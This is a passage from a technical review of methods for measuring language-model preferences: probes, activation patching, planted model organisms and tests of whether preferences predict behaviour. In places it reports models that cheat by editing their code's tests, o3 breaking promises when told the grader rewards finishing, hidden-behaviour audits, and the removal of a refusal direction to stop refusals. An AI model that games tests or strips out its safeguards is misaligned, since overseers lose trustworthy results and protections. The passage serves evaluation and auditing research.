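Other base models had strong habits before any post-training. Laubrock found that the base version of OLMo 2 called 89% of a set of chat messages AI-written when the two options came in one order, and none of them when the order was reversed. In earlier comparisons, instruction tuning reduced Llama 3.1 8B's bias towards one answer word, and tuned models favoured the letter A about as much as base models did. Fine-tuning can thus introduce a habit, reduce it or leave it unchanged, so an evaluator has to test which happened for each model and habit.

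### Reading a property from activations

As a language model processes a prompt, each layer of the network computes a list of activations for every token. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the prompt from these numbers. If h is the list of activations at one position, a typical probe estimates

P(property is present) = σ(w·h + w₀),

where σ is the logistic curve, w contains one weight for each activation and w₀ is a constant. The weights define a direction, and the further the activations lie along it, the more probable the property. Researchers fit the weights on labelled examples and test the probe on new ones. The model doesn't have to answer a question correctly, or at all, for a probe to work.

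Laubrock used probes to test whether post-training changes what a model represents or only how it turns those representations into an answer. Models from six families, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, judged whether German texts came from a person or an AI, a question with a known answer. The human texts were chat messages that students had written for the study, segments of local newspaper articles, and textbook summaries, all with AI-written counterparts.

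Each model's graded answer was the log-probability of "AI" minus that of "human", averaged over both orders of the options. Laubrock converted the answers and the probes' results into the sensitivity measure d', which is 0 for guessing. The table gives the ranges for the answers of the six base models and their final versions, all given the same plain prompt.

| Texts | Probes, median d' | Base models' answers | Post-trained models' answers |
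|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 1.35 | −0.68 to −0.05 | −0.81 to +0.28 |
| Newspaper segments | 2.66 | −0.36 to +0.60 | −1.01 to +0.07 |
| Textbook summaries | 3.70 | −0.12 to +1.64 | −0.49 to +0.68 |

The probes separated human from AI texts well in every model, but most of the models' answers were close to chance or worse. When Laubrock shuffled the labels, the probes fell to chance, so they had not simply memorised the texts.

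Post-training lowered the sensitivity of the answers by 0.34 on average, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.56. If a model that was purely guessing fell by that much, it would rate a randomly chosen AI text as more AI-like than a randomly chosen human text only 41% of the time, instead of 50%. Sensitivity fell in 39 of 54 comparisons across three wordings of the prompt, but only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and text type declined under all three wordings. In the models with published checkpoints, most of the change came during supervised fine-tuning and little during later stages. For example, the sensitivity of the reasoning version of OLMo 3 on the newspaper segments fell from +0.60 to +0.08 during that first stage.

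### Why a response bias cannot reverse the order

A habit of saying "human" would explain why many of these models gave the same answer to nearly every text, but not why their graded answers were worse than chance. A fixed preference for "human" lowers every text's score by the same amount. If an AI text scores 1.0 and a human text 0.4, subtracting 2 gives −1.0 and −1.6. The model now calls both texts human, but the AI text still has the higher score. Sensitivity, which here depends only on the order of the scores, stays the same.

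A negative d' means that human texts tend to score higher on "AI" than AI texts do. After post-training, Gemma 3 12B had a d' of −0.81 on the chat messages, so an AI message scored higher than a human one in only 28% of pairs. Features of the texts must have caused this reversal. Laubrock found that most post-trained models treated long words, nouns, adjectives and hard-to-read text as signs of AI. Here, the AI messages imitated casual chat and used more verbs, while the students' messages contained more long words and adjectives.

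Laubrock also placed labelled examples in the prompt. Sixteen examples reliably raised sensitivity in 8 of 11 model versions on the chat messages and in 4 of 6 on the textbook summaries, so part of the problem was that the models took the wrong features as signs of AI. Even with the examples, the post-trained model remained less sensitive than its base model in all five direct comparisons.

### Negated statements, where post-training helped

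Laubrock also asked the models to judge statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", using 748 pairs, each with one true and one false statement. The highest d' the method could measure here was 4.54, which requires ordering all or nearly all pairs correctly. Probes on all six base models reached this maximum, but the models' answers often did not.

| Model | Answers before post-training | Answers after post-training |
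|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.80 |

The two Gemma base models gave "True" and "False" so little probability that their first figures are uncertain. The base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus answered "False" to almost every negated statement. They also seem not to have processed the negation, since a probe trained on their activations for simple statements classified negated statements backwards (d' of −1.28 and −1.43), apparently tracking only whether the city and country belonged together. After supervised fine-tuning, the same kind of probe classified negated statements correctly.

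Post-training hardly changed the answers to questions about other facts when the questions contained no negation. The base models already answered these nearly as well as the probes did, so their internal states held little further information for the answers to use. In this study, post-training helped where a model represented the truth but misread the question.

This also affects tests with reverse-worded items. If a base model ignores "not" and its chat version doesn't, the chat version will look less biased on a questionnaire that contains negations, even if its preference for certain answers hasn't changed. Here too, it is therefore safer to reverse items with opposite words than with negations.

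### Exchanging layers and activations

A probe can show that two versions of a model represent the same property, but not which part of the network makes their answers differ. Laubrock tested this with model stitching, which builds a hybrid from the lower layers of one version and the upper layers of the other. If post-training had changed only the final step of producing an answer, the upper layers would determine the hybrid's answers.

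The lower layers mattered much more. On the textbook summaries, d' was +0.43 for the Apertus base model and −0.04 after supervised fine-tuning. A hybrid with the first 8 of its 32 layers from the base model and the rest from the fine-tuned version scored +0.59. The opposite hybrid, with only its first 8 layers from the fine-tuned version, scored −0.50. For OLMo 2, the first 6 fine-tuned layers were enough to reproduce the whole decline.

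The Apertus hybrids scored outside the range of the two original versions, so combining them had some effect. The hybrids judged simple facts about as well as the originals, so stitching didn't disturb the models in general, though small disturbances matter less for judgements that are so far from chance. Stitching therefore shows that the lower layers' weights can carry the change, but not that they compute it.

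Activation patching is more selective. It runs both versions on the same prompt, then replaces one version's activations at chosen tokens and one layer with the other's. This table gives the results for Apertus on the textbook summaries at layer 16:

| Tokens exchanged | Fine-tuned version with base activations | Base model with fine-tuned activations |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.04 | +0.43 |
| The text being judged | −0.11 | +0.43 |
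| The question after the text | +0.41 | −0.42 |

Exchanging the activations for the text made almost no difference, but exchanging those for the question restored or removed the base model's ability. OLMo 2 showed the same pattern. By the middle of the network, the difference was in how the model processed the question, not in its activations for the text.

Results at the lower layers varied more between models. When the base model received the activations for the text at layers 2 to 12, they accounted for 22–46% of the change in Apertus but none of it in OLMo 2. On negated statements, OLMo 2's activations for the statement itself accounted for up to 82% of the improvement at layer 12, while the maximum in the three other models tested ranged from 19% to 45%. Supervised fine-tuning had therefore changed how OLMo 2 represented negated statements, as well as how it answered.

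These results bear on the superficial alignment hypothesis, the view that a model acquires its knowledge during pretraining and that post-training mainly teaches it a format and style. Laubrock traces the hypothesis to the 2023 paper *LIMA*, which, according to Itzhak and colleagues, brought out strong abilities by fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples. In Laubrock's study, probes for authorship worked almost equally well on both versions of the model when applied to the text's activations. They transferred much less well when applied where the model forms its answer, with a loss in d' of 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper layers. This partly supports the hypothesis, since much of the representation survived. But post-training also involved the early layers and made some judgements much better or worse, which goes well beyond style.

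### What 2,000 labelled examples did

To test whether training data can determine how a model uses what it represents, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations. For some versions, the training data also included about 2,000 judgements of whether a news text came from a person or an AI. The labels on these judgements were correct, random or based on a stereotype. The stereotyped labels marked the more formal texts as "AI", regardless of who had written them. The table gives the d' of the resulting answers.

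| Test texts | No added judgements | Correct labels | Stereotyped labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New texts of the training kind | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.35 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.29 | −0.21 |

Training on correct labels for news texts greatly improved the model's answers on newspaper segments and textbook summaries but made them worse than chance on chat messages. A probe still separated the chat messages almost as well as before (1.32, compared with 1.42), so the model still had the information. It had apparently learned to apply the signs of AI-written news to chat, where they indicate the opposite. A news probe from the original base model supports this explanation. Its scores for individual chat messages correlated at 0.68 with the answers of the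 model trained on correct labels, but only at 0.04 with those of the model trained on random labels.

A small amount of training can therefore change a test result greatly while hardly changing the model's representation of the cases. If a developer trains a model on questions like those in a safety test, the improvement may be limited to cases with the same surface cues. The evaluator should include cases from a different setting, such as the chat messages used here.

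The experiment doesn't explain why ordinary post-training made authorship judgements worse. The version without added judgements didn't show the full decline seen in OLMo 2's official fine-tuned version, but it received only about 2% of the official conversations and a lighter form of training. In a keyword search of OLMo 2's fine-tuning data, Laubrock found 2,685 requests to judge statements as true or false and none to judge authorship. That fits the better answers on negated statements, but the search could have missed examples and can't show which ones caused the change.

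### Separating harmfulness from refusal

A model might refuse a request because it represents the request as harmful, or because some other feature triggers a refusal. Models sometimes call a harm wrong and help anyway, which suggests that recognising harm and refusing are partly separate. There is also evidence from activations in work by Arditi and colleagues, cited by Laubrock, which found that refusal depended on a single direction and that removing this direction stopped models from refusing. Automated tools can now make such edits with very little change to a model's other outputs.

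Those edits show that a developer, or an attacker, can remove refusal without rebuilding the model. They don't show whether the edited model still represents a harmful request as harmful. To find out, an evaluator needs requests on which harm and refusal disagree:

| | Model refuses | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Appropriate refusal | Harmful help |
| Harmless request | Needless refusal | Ordinary help |

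If the examples include only harmful requests the model refused and harmless requests it answered, a probe for harm and a probe for refusal train on identical labels and will be the same probe. The labels no longer match when the examples also include harmful requests it answered and harmless requests it refused, with all four groups equal in size. If the model represents harm separately from refusal, the harm probe should classify requests correctly in all four groups.

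A harm probe trained on activations from just before the reply could be detecting the coming refusal, which those activations already reflect. Training the probe on activations from the request's tokens reduces this risk. The evaluator can then remove the refusal direction from the model's activations and ask, in a separate prompt, whether the request is harmful. If the model starts to comply but still calls the request harmful, its judgement of harm doesn't depend on its tendency to refuse. If its judgement changes too, either judgement and refusal share a mechanism or the edit removed more than refusal.

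### From a successful probe to what the model knows

A successful probe may not show that the model knew the answer and failed to give it. One of Laubrock's baselines, a classifier that used only word frequencies and no language model, reached a d' of 1.73 on the chat messages, compared with the probes' median of 1.35. It was almost perfect on the other two kinds of text. A probe on the model's input, before any layer had processed it, reached 1.48 on the chat messages. The probes therefore showed that the texts contained useful cues and that the model's activations preserved them, but not that the model recognised an AI's writing.

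A probe for harm could succeed just by detecting words such as "bomb" or "poison". An evaluator should compare it with a word-frequency classifier on a test set that includes harmless requests containing these words and harmful requests without them. If the classifier does as well as the probe, the probe's success isn't evidence that the model has a concept of harm.

Probes can also fail when the kind of text changes. In the Gemma 3 models, a probe trained on newspaper segments sorted chat messages the wrong way round, with a median d' of about −0.5. Probes trained on chat messages transferred only weakly to newspaper segments. The models had no single direction that represented "written by an AI" in both kinds of text. Before treating a probe's direction as a concept such as honesty or harm, an evaluator should test the probe on kinds of text it wasn't trained on.

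Even if the model represents a property, its answers may not depend on it. This can be tested by steering the model along the probe's direction and measuring whether the answer changes more than it does for random directions. In 6 of Laubrock's 17 tests of authorship, steering had a clear effect, but always the opposite of the intended one. Shifting a text towards "AI" made the model more likely to answer "human". Laubrock treats this only as a consistency check. The steering took place where the model forms its answer, and the difference between human and AI texts there already includes the difference in the model's answers. None of the six results would remain statistically significant after correcting for the 17 tests.

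The strongest evidence that a model used its own representation comes from the training experiment. After Laubrock controlled for the scores of a word-frequency classifier, the news probe still correlated with the trained model's answers to the chat messages (0.63). The word-frequency scores had almost no correlation with those answers after controlling for the probe (0.06). The trained model's answers therefore depended on more than the words that a simple classifier picks up.

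### Limits of the base model as a reference

The base model is useful for measuring what post-training changed, but its answers don't show the model's opinions free of output habits. Base models have their own habits, such as OLMo 2's dependence on the order of the options. Their pretraining data may also contain text that resembles instructions, which Laubrock suggests is why the base versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 already handled negated statements perfectly. Comparing a base model with its post-trained version may therefore mean comparing two stages of similar training.

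The plain prompt makes the comparison fair by isolating the effect of training, but people will normally encounter the assistant through its chat template. Replacing the plain prompt with each model's chat template lowered d' from −0.81 to −1.09 for the post-trained Gemma 3 12B on the chat messages, but raised it from −0.44 to −0.16 for OLMo 2 on the textbook summaries.

The size of a preference is also hard to compare between the two versions, because they use probabilities differently. By the rules of probability, raising the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80%, as Laubrock did, should raise the log-odds of "AI" by ln 16 = 2.77. The log-odds moved by 0.18 to 1.40 in the base models and by 3.67 to 10.93 in five of the six post-trained models. Post-trained models also generally gave more extreme log-odds. Within one class of texts, the standard deviation of their log-odds was 0.61 to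 2.89, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 for the base models.

A stronger preference after post-training may only mean that the model expresses all its preferences more strongly. Suppose a base model favours honesty over loyalty by 0.4 in log-odds, and its scores typically vary between dilemmas with a spread of 0.4. If its chat version favours honesty by 2 with a spread of 2, the raw preference has grown fivefold but the preference relative to the spread is unchanged. Evaluators should report both the raw and the relative preference, along with the answer mass.

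Finally, a difference between the base model's answer and the post-trained model's doesn't show which is closer to the model's disposition. Post-training made judgements about authorship less accurate and several models' judgements of negated statements more accurate, but evaluators could tell only because they knew the correct answers. On a value question without a known answer, an evaluator can show that training changed the response but needs other evidence to decide which version better reflects what the model tends to prefer.

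## Checking whether a correction has recovered the disposition

Value questions have no answer key, so an evaluator who has corrected a score for output habits needs another way to check that the corrected score reflects the model's disposition. The table lists four tests, with those that are easiest to pass for the wrong reason near the top.

| Test | What passing looks like | What failing looks like |
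|---|---|---|
| Unseen forms | The corrected score stays the same under orders, labels or wordings that the correction did not use | The score moves with the new form |
| Different methods | Methods with different weaknesses give the same result | They disagree about what the model prefers, or how strongly |
| Planted disposition | The method finds a preference that researchers trained into a model, and finds none in a model without it | It misses the preference, or gives both models the same score |
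| Behaviour elsewhere | The score predicts what the model does in another setting | The score predicts nothing, although the setting can register a difference |

### Why stable scores and agreeing methods can share a bias

For the unseen-form test, the evaluator sets some forms of the question aside before estimating the correction. Suppose swapping the order and letters of two options gives a corrected stance of +0.40 in favour of reporting an error. The evaluator then asks the question in the forms set aside, one with numbers instead of letters and another with "oppose" instead of "approve". The correction would pass if these gave stances of +0.37 and +0.43, but fail if one gave −0.05, because it would have removed only the habits tied to the forms used to estimate it.

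A score that fails this test will also do badly on the later ones. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains the standard rule that a measure's correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of its reliability, which is the share of its variation that reappears when someone measures again. With a reliability of 0.40, the highest possible correlation is 0.63, even if the disposition completely determines the behaviour.

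Researchers rely most on agreement between methods to validate their measurements. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) reviewed 50 tasks that use language models as measuring instruments. In 38 of them, researchers checked the results against another method. Of the 42 tasks with any validation, 28 had only one kind.

Agreement between two methods is weak evidence when the methods resemble each other. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five frontier models which of two potential donation recipients they preferred, and separately had them rank 36 recipients in one list. The rankings from the two methods correlated at 0.91 to 0.92. The models could also rank the names alphabetically, and that order had no relation to their preferences, so the rankings were not arbitrary. But a tendency to pick the better-known name would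 affect both methods and make them agree.

A shared bias can make methods agree, just as it makes questionnaire items correlate. If the disposition accounts for 80% of the variance in each method's scores and independent error accounts for the rest, the correlation between the methods is 0.80. It is also 0.80 if the disposition accounts for only 20% of the variance and a bias that both methods share accounts for 60%. Scores on unseen forms can likewise agree with scores on the old ones if the bias affects both equally. For instance, a position-locked model averages 0.50 under every new wording as long as the evaluator keeps swapping the options.

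A multitrait-multimethod matrix can expose some shared biases. The evaluator measures several traits with several methods, then checks whether scores correlate more strongly when they share a trait or when they share a method. Suppose caution measured by lettered choices correlates at 0.7 with caution measured by free text, while caution and honesty, both measured by lettered choices, correlate at 0.2. The scores then depend more on the trait than on the method. If both correlations are 0.7, the lettered format may account for much of the score. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used such a matrix to compare two questionnaires. To check the questionnaire against behaviour, the researchers relied mainly on human ratings of 300 responses, because a language model judge might share biases with the models under test.

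The matrix can't reveal a bias that affects every method of measuring one trait, such as the misreading of "harmful" as "mentions a weapon". Huang's ratings and free-text decisions could share such an error because they came from the same stories.

### Testing a measure on a planted preference

To have a known disposition to check against, researchers can train a preference or goal into a model and then test whether the measurement detects it. They often call such a model a model organism.

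In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used this approach to validate a measure of reward-seeking, which is a model's tendency to do whatever it believes is rewarded by the grader, the automated process that scores its work during training. They made three versions of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which served the preferences of users, the grader and OpenAI's leadership respectively. For each version, they instructed the original model to serve those preferences and kept the runs in which it did. They then had the model rewrite its reasoning to leave out the instruction, and fine-tuned it on the rewritten runs.

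The measure changes what a model believes and records how its behaviour changes. One copy of the model trains on thousands of invented memos, articles and style guides in which the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in the Python programming language) and users prefer ordinary loops. A second copy trains on documents with the two preferences exchanged. Both copies then write programs. If R is the share of programs with comprehensions, the gap is

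R(grader wants comprehensions, users want loops) − R(grader wants loops, users want comprehensions).

A positive gap means the model agrees with the grader. The two copies work like a flip pair, because a general tendency to favor comprehensions raises both shares and cancels out of the gap.

On short programming tasks, every model's gaps favoured the authority it had learned to serve. The grader-serving model, for example, had a gap of 81 percentage points in the grader's favour when the documents set the grader against users. Using three different targets mattered because a method that always pointed to the grader would have been right about only one model.

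The planted models had already exposed a flaw in an earlier version of the measure. Its documents described the wishes of only one authority, and behaviour shifted by about the same amount whichever authority they described. The models' reasoning showed why: when the documents said that EU law favoured comprehensions, the leadership-serving model inferred that the leadership must want them too. Repeating the measurement under new forms might never have revealed the flaw, because the model could have made the same mistaken inference each time.

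The one exception to the good results was the user-serving model, which leaned slightly towards the grader over users on three of the four sets of coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the model rather than the measure. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, the training did shift the gaps towards users, and separate checks showed that this model had learned its role least firmly. The explanation is plausible, but if researchers can attribute every wrong result to a poorly planted disposition, no result can count as evidence against the measure.

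They can avoid this by deciding in advance how strong the planted behaviour must be. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) did so for 13 models from *AuditBench* (2026), a suite of models with hidden behaviours. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it. The lower end of the confidence interval for its lead over an unmodified model also had to exceed 20 percentage points. Seven of the 13 models passed.

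Højmark and colleagues also tested two models made by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Redwood had used reinforcement learning on coding tasks to produce models that cheated by editing the tests of their code. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. Redwood had independently got the impression that gpt-oss-120b absorbed the training more strongly than Kimi K2.5, which fits its larger increase.

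They then applied the measure to OpenAI's o3 at different stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. A late version broke an explicit promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewarded finishing the task, compared with 9% after reading that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

The validation supports positive results like these better than it supports null results. Højmark and colleagues revised the documents and training many times before the measure worked reliably. If the measure shows no gap in a new model, the model may not be seeking reward, or the documents may not have changed its beliefs.

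### How the making of planted models affects audits

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, studied how the way a bias is trained into a model affects what an auditor finds. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to have one of three biases when answering medical questions, such as recommending low doses for Asian patients. They kept 163 versions in which the bias was strong enough and had another language model question each version to find the bias, with or without tools for reading that version's activations.

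The auditor's success depended heavily on the type of bias. It found the race bias most easily and the age bias least easily. Without the tools, it also succeeded more often on models whose written reasoning mentioned the bias more often (a correlation of 0.79).

Supervised fine-tuning also damaged medical accuracy more than direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. An evaluator can't assume that such damage makes every audit easier or every audit harder. Among the race-bias models, a tool that reads words from activations revealed more about the bias in models with higher medical accuracy (0.49). Among the gender-bias models, it revealed less in those that had kept more of their chat quality (−0.40).

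Some of this variation could come from differences in how strongly the models show the planted trait. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, largely ruled this out. They planted harmless traits, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven training methods for each, and adjusted the training until the different versions showed the same trait about equally often. Tools for reading activations still found the trait much more easily in some versions than in others. It was often among the hardest to find when the planted data was part of the model's normal preference training, which is probably the method most like how a preference arises naturally.

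These studies tested tools for finding hidden behaviour, not corrections for output habits, but a correction may likewise recover a preference planted by one method and miss the same preference planted by another. The evaluator should therefore plant the preference by several methods and report the worst result as well as the average.

### Planting a preference and a habit together

A correction has to keep the preference's effect on the score and remove the habit's. A model with only a planted preference tests whether the correction keeps the preference, and a model with only a planted habit tests whether it removes the habit. The decisive design uses four models, one for each combination of preference and habit being present or absent. A good correction detects the preference in both models that have it, and adding the habit doesn't change the corrected score.

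Suppose the planted preference is to report an error to a client, and the planted habit is to choose the first option. The researchers could plant the preference through free-text decisions, which have no first option, and the habit through choices between meaningless strings, which have no ethical content. The model with neither should get the same amount of neutral training, so that fine-tuning itself doesn't create a difference. Before the test, the researchers should confirm the preference in new free-text decisions and the habit in choices between new meaningless strings.

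The numbers in the next table are invented. The preference adds 1 to the log-odds of reporting the error, and the habit adds 1.5 to the log-odds of choosing the first option. The first two columns of results come from a test that always lists "report" first, and the last two from a test that uses both orders. Each score is the estimated probability of choosing "report".

| Model | No correction | Batch calibration | Average of both orders | Fit with an order term |
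|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Preference only | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Habit only | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| **Preference effect** | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| **Habit effect** | 0.26 | 0.00 | −0.04 | 0.00 |

If N, P, H and B are the scores of the models with neither, the preference only, the habit only and both, the last two rows are

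preference effect = [(P − N) + (B − H)] / 2

habit effect = [(H − N) + (B − P)] / 2.

Without a correction, the habit affects the score more than the preference does. Batch calibration removes the habit completely, but it also removes the preference, because "report" always comes first. A researcher who had planted only a habit would have judged batch calibration a perfect correction.

Averaging the two orders gives the right answer for the first three models. The known weakness of averaging, a pull towards 0.5, appears only in the model with both features. The fit with an order term gives the right answer for every model, but only because the invented numbers follow its formula exactly. A trained habit might be stronger on some questions than on others, and a real experiment would show how much that matters.

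In the experiment, half of the planted preferences should be against reporting, so that a method that always favours reporting can't pass. The preferences should also be weak enough that the habit can change some answers. The person applying the correction shouldn't know which model is which.

No published study appears to have run this design. The nearest precedent is *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023), which fine-tuned models to make systematic errors only when the name "Bob" was in the prompt, so the researchers knew both the right answer and the planted wrong one. The best probe recovered 89% of the loss in AUC that the planted errors caused, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train it. But the study tested whether a probe could recover knowledge, not preferences such as a liking for a position or a word.

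*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) planted biases in the answers that a judge compares instead of in the judge itself. Two people checked 200 rewritten examples from two automated pipelines. They found that the rewriting added the intended bias in 95% of examples from one pipeline and 87% from the other, and kept the answers' quality ranking unchanged in 97% and 96%. The four-model design needs a similar check to confirm that planting the habit did not also change the preference.

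### Whether planted traits resemble natural ones

A preference planted with a few thousand examples may be stronger, narrower or more superficial than one that arises during ordinary training. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that their fine-tuning probably taught surface patterns rather than deep preferences. *AuditBench* warns that behaviours trained explicitly and narrowly may be easier to find than those that emerge more diffusely.

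Planting a trait can also damage a model's other preferences. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, trained models on invented documents and then measured how decisively they chose among 500 unrelated outcomes. On a scale where 0 is an even split and 100 is complete consistency, Qwen3-14B's score fell from 65.3 to 33.4 and Llama 3.3 70B's from 84.8 to 41.6. The training also damaged beliefs. For example, Qwen's estimate of the chance that Harry Potter is real rose from 1% to 55%.

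Nutter and colleagues reduced the damage by training the base model on the documents and adding the resulting change in its weights to the post-trained model. Decisiveness was then 44.5 for Qwen and 73.3 for Llama. The method also weakened the planted trait, especially in Llama, whose score for showing it fell from 74.6 to 42.5 out of 100.

*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found similar damage by asking models the same questions repeatedly. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI averaged about 1.06 different positions per question, where 1 means complete consistency. Narrow fine-tuning multiplied the number of positions by roughly 1.1 to 2.3, depending on the model. The two least consistent models had also lost 16 and 20 points on school maths problems, so general damage may explain some of their inconsistency.

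A correction might therefore fail on a planted model because the model no longer gives stable answers, or succeed because the planted preference is unusually strong. Comparing the model that has neither planted feature with the original model shows how much damage the fine-tuning did. If the damage is small, failing the four-model test is good evidence against a correction, since a method that misses a strong planted preference is unlikely to recover a weaker natural one. Passing is less conclusive, so it helps to also test the correction on models like Redwood's, whose behaviour came from reinforcement learning on ordinary coding tasks and whose makers had no stake in the measure.

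### Preferences that did not improve a model's work

A model's natural preferences have no known answer to check a measurement against, but they may affect its behavior. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models do better work for outcomes they prefer. They estimated the utilities of seven models from forced choices, following the method of Mazeika and colleagues. Some outcomes were policies, and others were saving people of various religions or nationalities, or animals of various species. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices.

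Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations from Chinese as competition entries. According to the prompt, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models judged each pair of entries in both orders without seeing the promised outcomes.

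| Comparison | Share won by the first condition, without ties |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Exhortation to do well against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The interval for the preferred outcomes ran from 48.7% to 53.6%. No combination of model and task showed a clear advantage for them, while the exhortation had a clear effect in 25 of 28. Any average gain from preferred outcomes is therefore at most about a seventh of the gain from the exhortation.

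Zhou and Ackerman ruled out several simple explanations. Larger differences in utility did not produce larger differences in quality, and letting the models reason before writing essays did not help. The models also had room to improve, since the exhortation easily beat the plain prompt, but the preferred outcomes gave no improvement over it.

The exhortation shows that the models could write better and that the judges would notice. It is weaker evidence about whether a promised outcome could motivate the models, because it is a direct instruction to do well. The harmful outcomes are a closer comparison. They show that a stated consequence can affect quality, though training against helping with harm might explain that result. In three of the four sets, even the less preferred outcome saved lives, so most comparisons were between a good outcome and a better one.

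Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that preferences act as incentives or affect behaviour in other contexts. Their experiment supports the claim about incentives well for these models and tasks, but the claim about behaviour in other contexts covers much more than writing quality.

### Preferences that did predict behaviour

Slama and colleagues found several links between preferences and behaviour in their five models. The models' stated preferences correlated with their recommendations at 0.94 to 0.98 when a user asked which of two recipients to donate to, and at 0.80 to 0.91 when the user asked how to divide $100,000. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look that preferences predict behaviour, because asking a model where to donate is similar to asking which recipient it prefers.

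Refusals are a more independent measure. All five models declined to give donation advice more often when it involved recipients lower in their preference ranking, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. These preferences may not have caused the refusals, since a controversial recipient could be both low in the ranking and risky to recommend.

Preferences had much less effect on performance. The models answered reading questions for a user who would donate the prize money to a particular recipient. Two models were more accurate for recipients they preferred, one tended to be less accurate for them, and two showed no relationship. In the model with the strongest relationship, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred. Longer tasks with tools showed no effect, though the samples were too small to rule out a slight one. The results are consistent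 with Zhou and Ackerman's, since preferences affected advice but had little effect on the quality of work.

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) looked for preferences in answers that were supposed to be neutral. In one experiment, models said which leisure activities they preferred and then, in a separate conversation, were asked to choose randomly between two activities for a user. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models tended to pick the activities they had said they preferred. In another experiment, models estimated the number of spots on all living giraffes, and most shifted their estimates towards whichever answer would lead the user to donate to a good cause.

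The leisure experiment tests prediction because it measured the preferences separately. The giraffe experiment can't show that a preference score predicts anything, because Betley and colleagues inferred the models' values from the shift itself. In an exploratory experiment, models also put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. Zhou and Ackerman did not find this kind of effect, and it needs a larger test.

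A preference can also be stronger in one setting than in another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated preferences from standard questionnaires and from strategic games. Every model appeared to put a much higher weight on environmental outcomes in the questionnaires than in the games, so an evaluator could not have used the questionnaire weights to predict how the models would play.

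In some experiments, models choose between tasks and then carry out the ones they chose. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models this way in *AI Revealed Preferences*. The models shared several preferences, such as technical work over real estate work. The choice was still forced, so this design needs counterbalancing too.

### What a null result can show

When a score fails to predict behaviour, the evaluator can check several possible reasons:

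- The setting may be unable to register a difference. A control that should have an effect, such as an exhortation, tests this.
- The sample may be too small. The confidence interval shows how large an effect the data could have missed.
- The model may ignore or disbelieve the promised outcome. The evaluator can ask about it in a separate copy of the conversation, and try outcomes that the model's work could plausibly bring about.
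- The score may come from an output habit. The unseen-form and planted-disposition tests help to detect this.
- The preference may be real but not work as an incentive.

Zhou and Ackerman's controls make the first two explanations unlikely. The harmful outcomes suggest that models don't ignore all consequences, though a model might still doubt that a sponsor would save 1,000 people because of an essay.

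The utilities predicted a high share of the model's choices, but those choices could still come from a habit. Most of the outcomes included a number, such as 60 pandas or 1,000 people, and a tendency to pick the larger number would make many choices predictable, whether or not it reflected concern for the lives. That tendency can't explain all the results, since the utilities also predicted 92.1% of choices between policies, which were not counts of lives saved.

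The last explanation is also plausible. A translator may prefer one charity to another and still translate equally well for both. Post-training rewards models for good work regardless of who benefits, and Slama and colleagues suggest that this training may outweigh any preference among recipients. A model could then have a stable disposition to judge one outcome better without being disposed to work harder for it.

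The behaviour test should therefore match the claim. If the claim is that a model would favour one nationality when distributing aid, the evaluator should have the model distribute aid in a realistic setting. Finding no difference in essay quality would not show that the model is safe to use, because it could act on its ranking of nationalities without any extra effort.

### What to report

A report on a corrected score should let other people repeat the measurement and judge whether it failed. It needs these items:

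- **Forms used.** List every wording, order, set of labels and answer format, the number of repeats, and which forms the evaluator kept out of the correction.
- **Habit estimates beside the score.** Give the corrected and uncorrected scores, the size of each habit, their intervals, and the rates of refusal and neutral answers.
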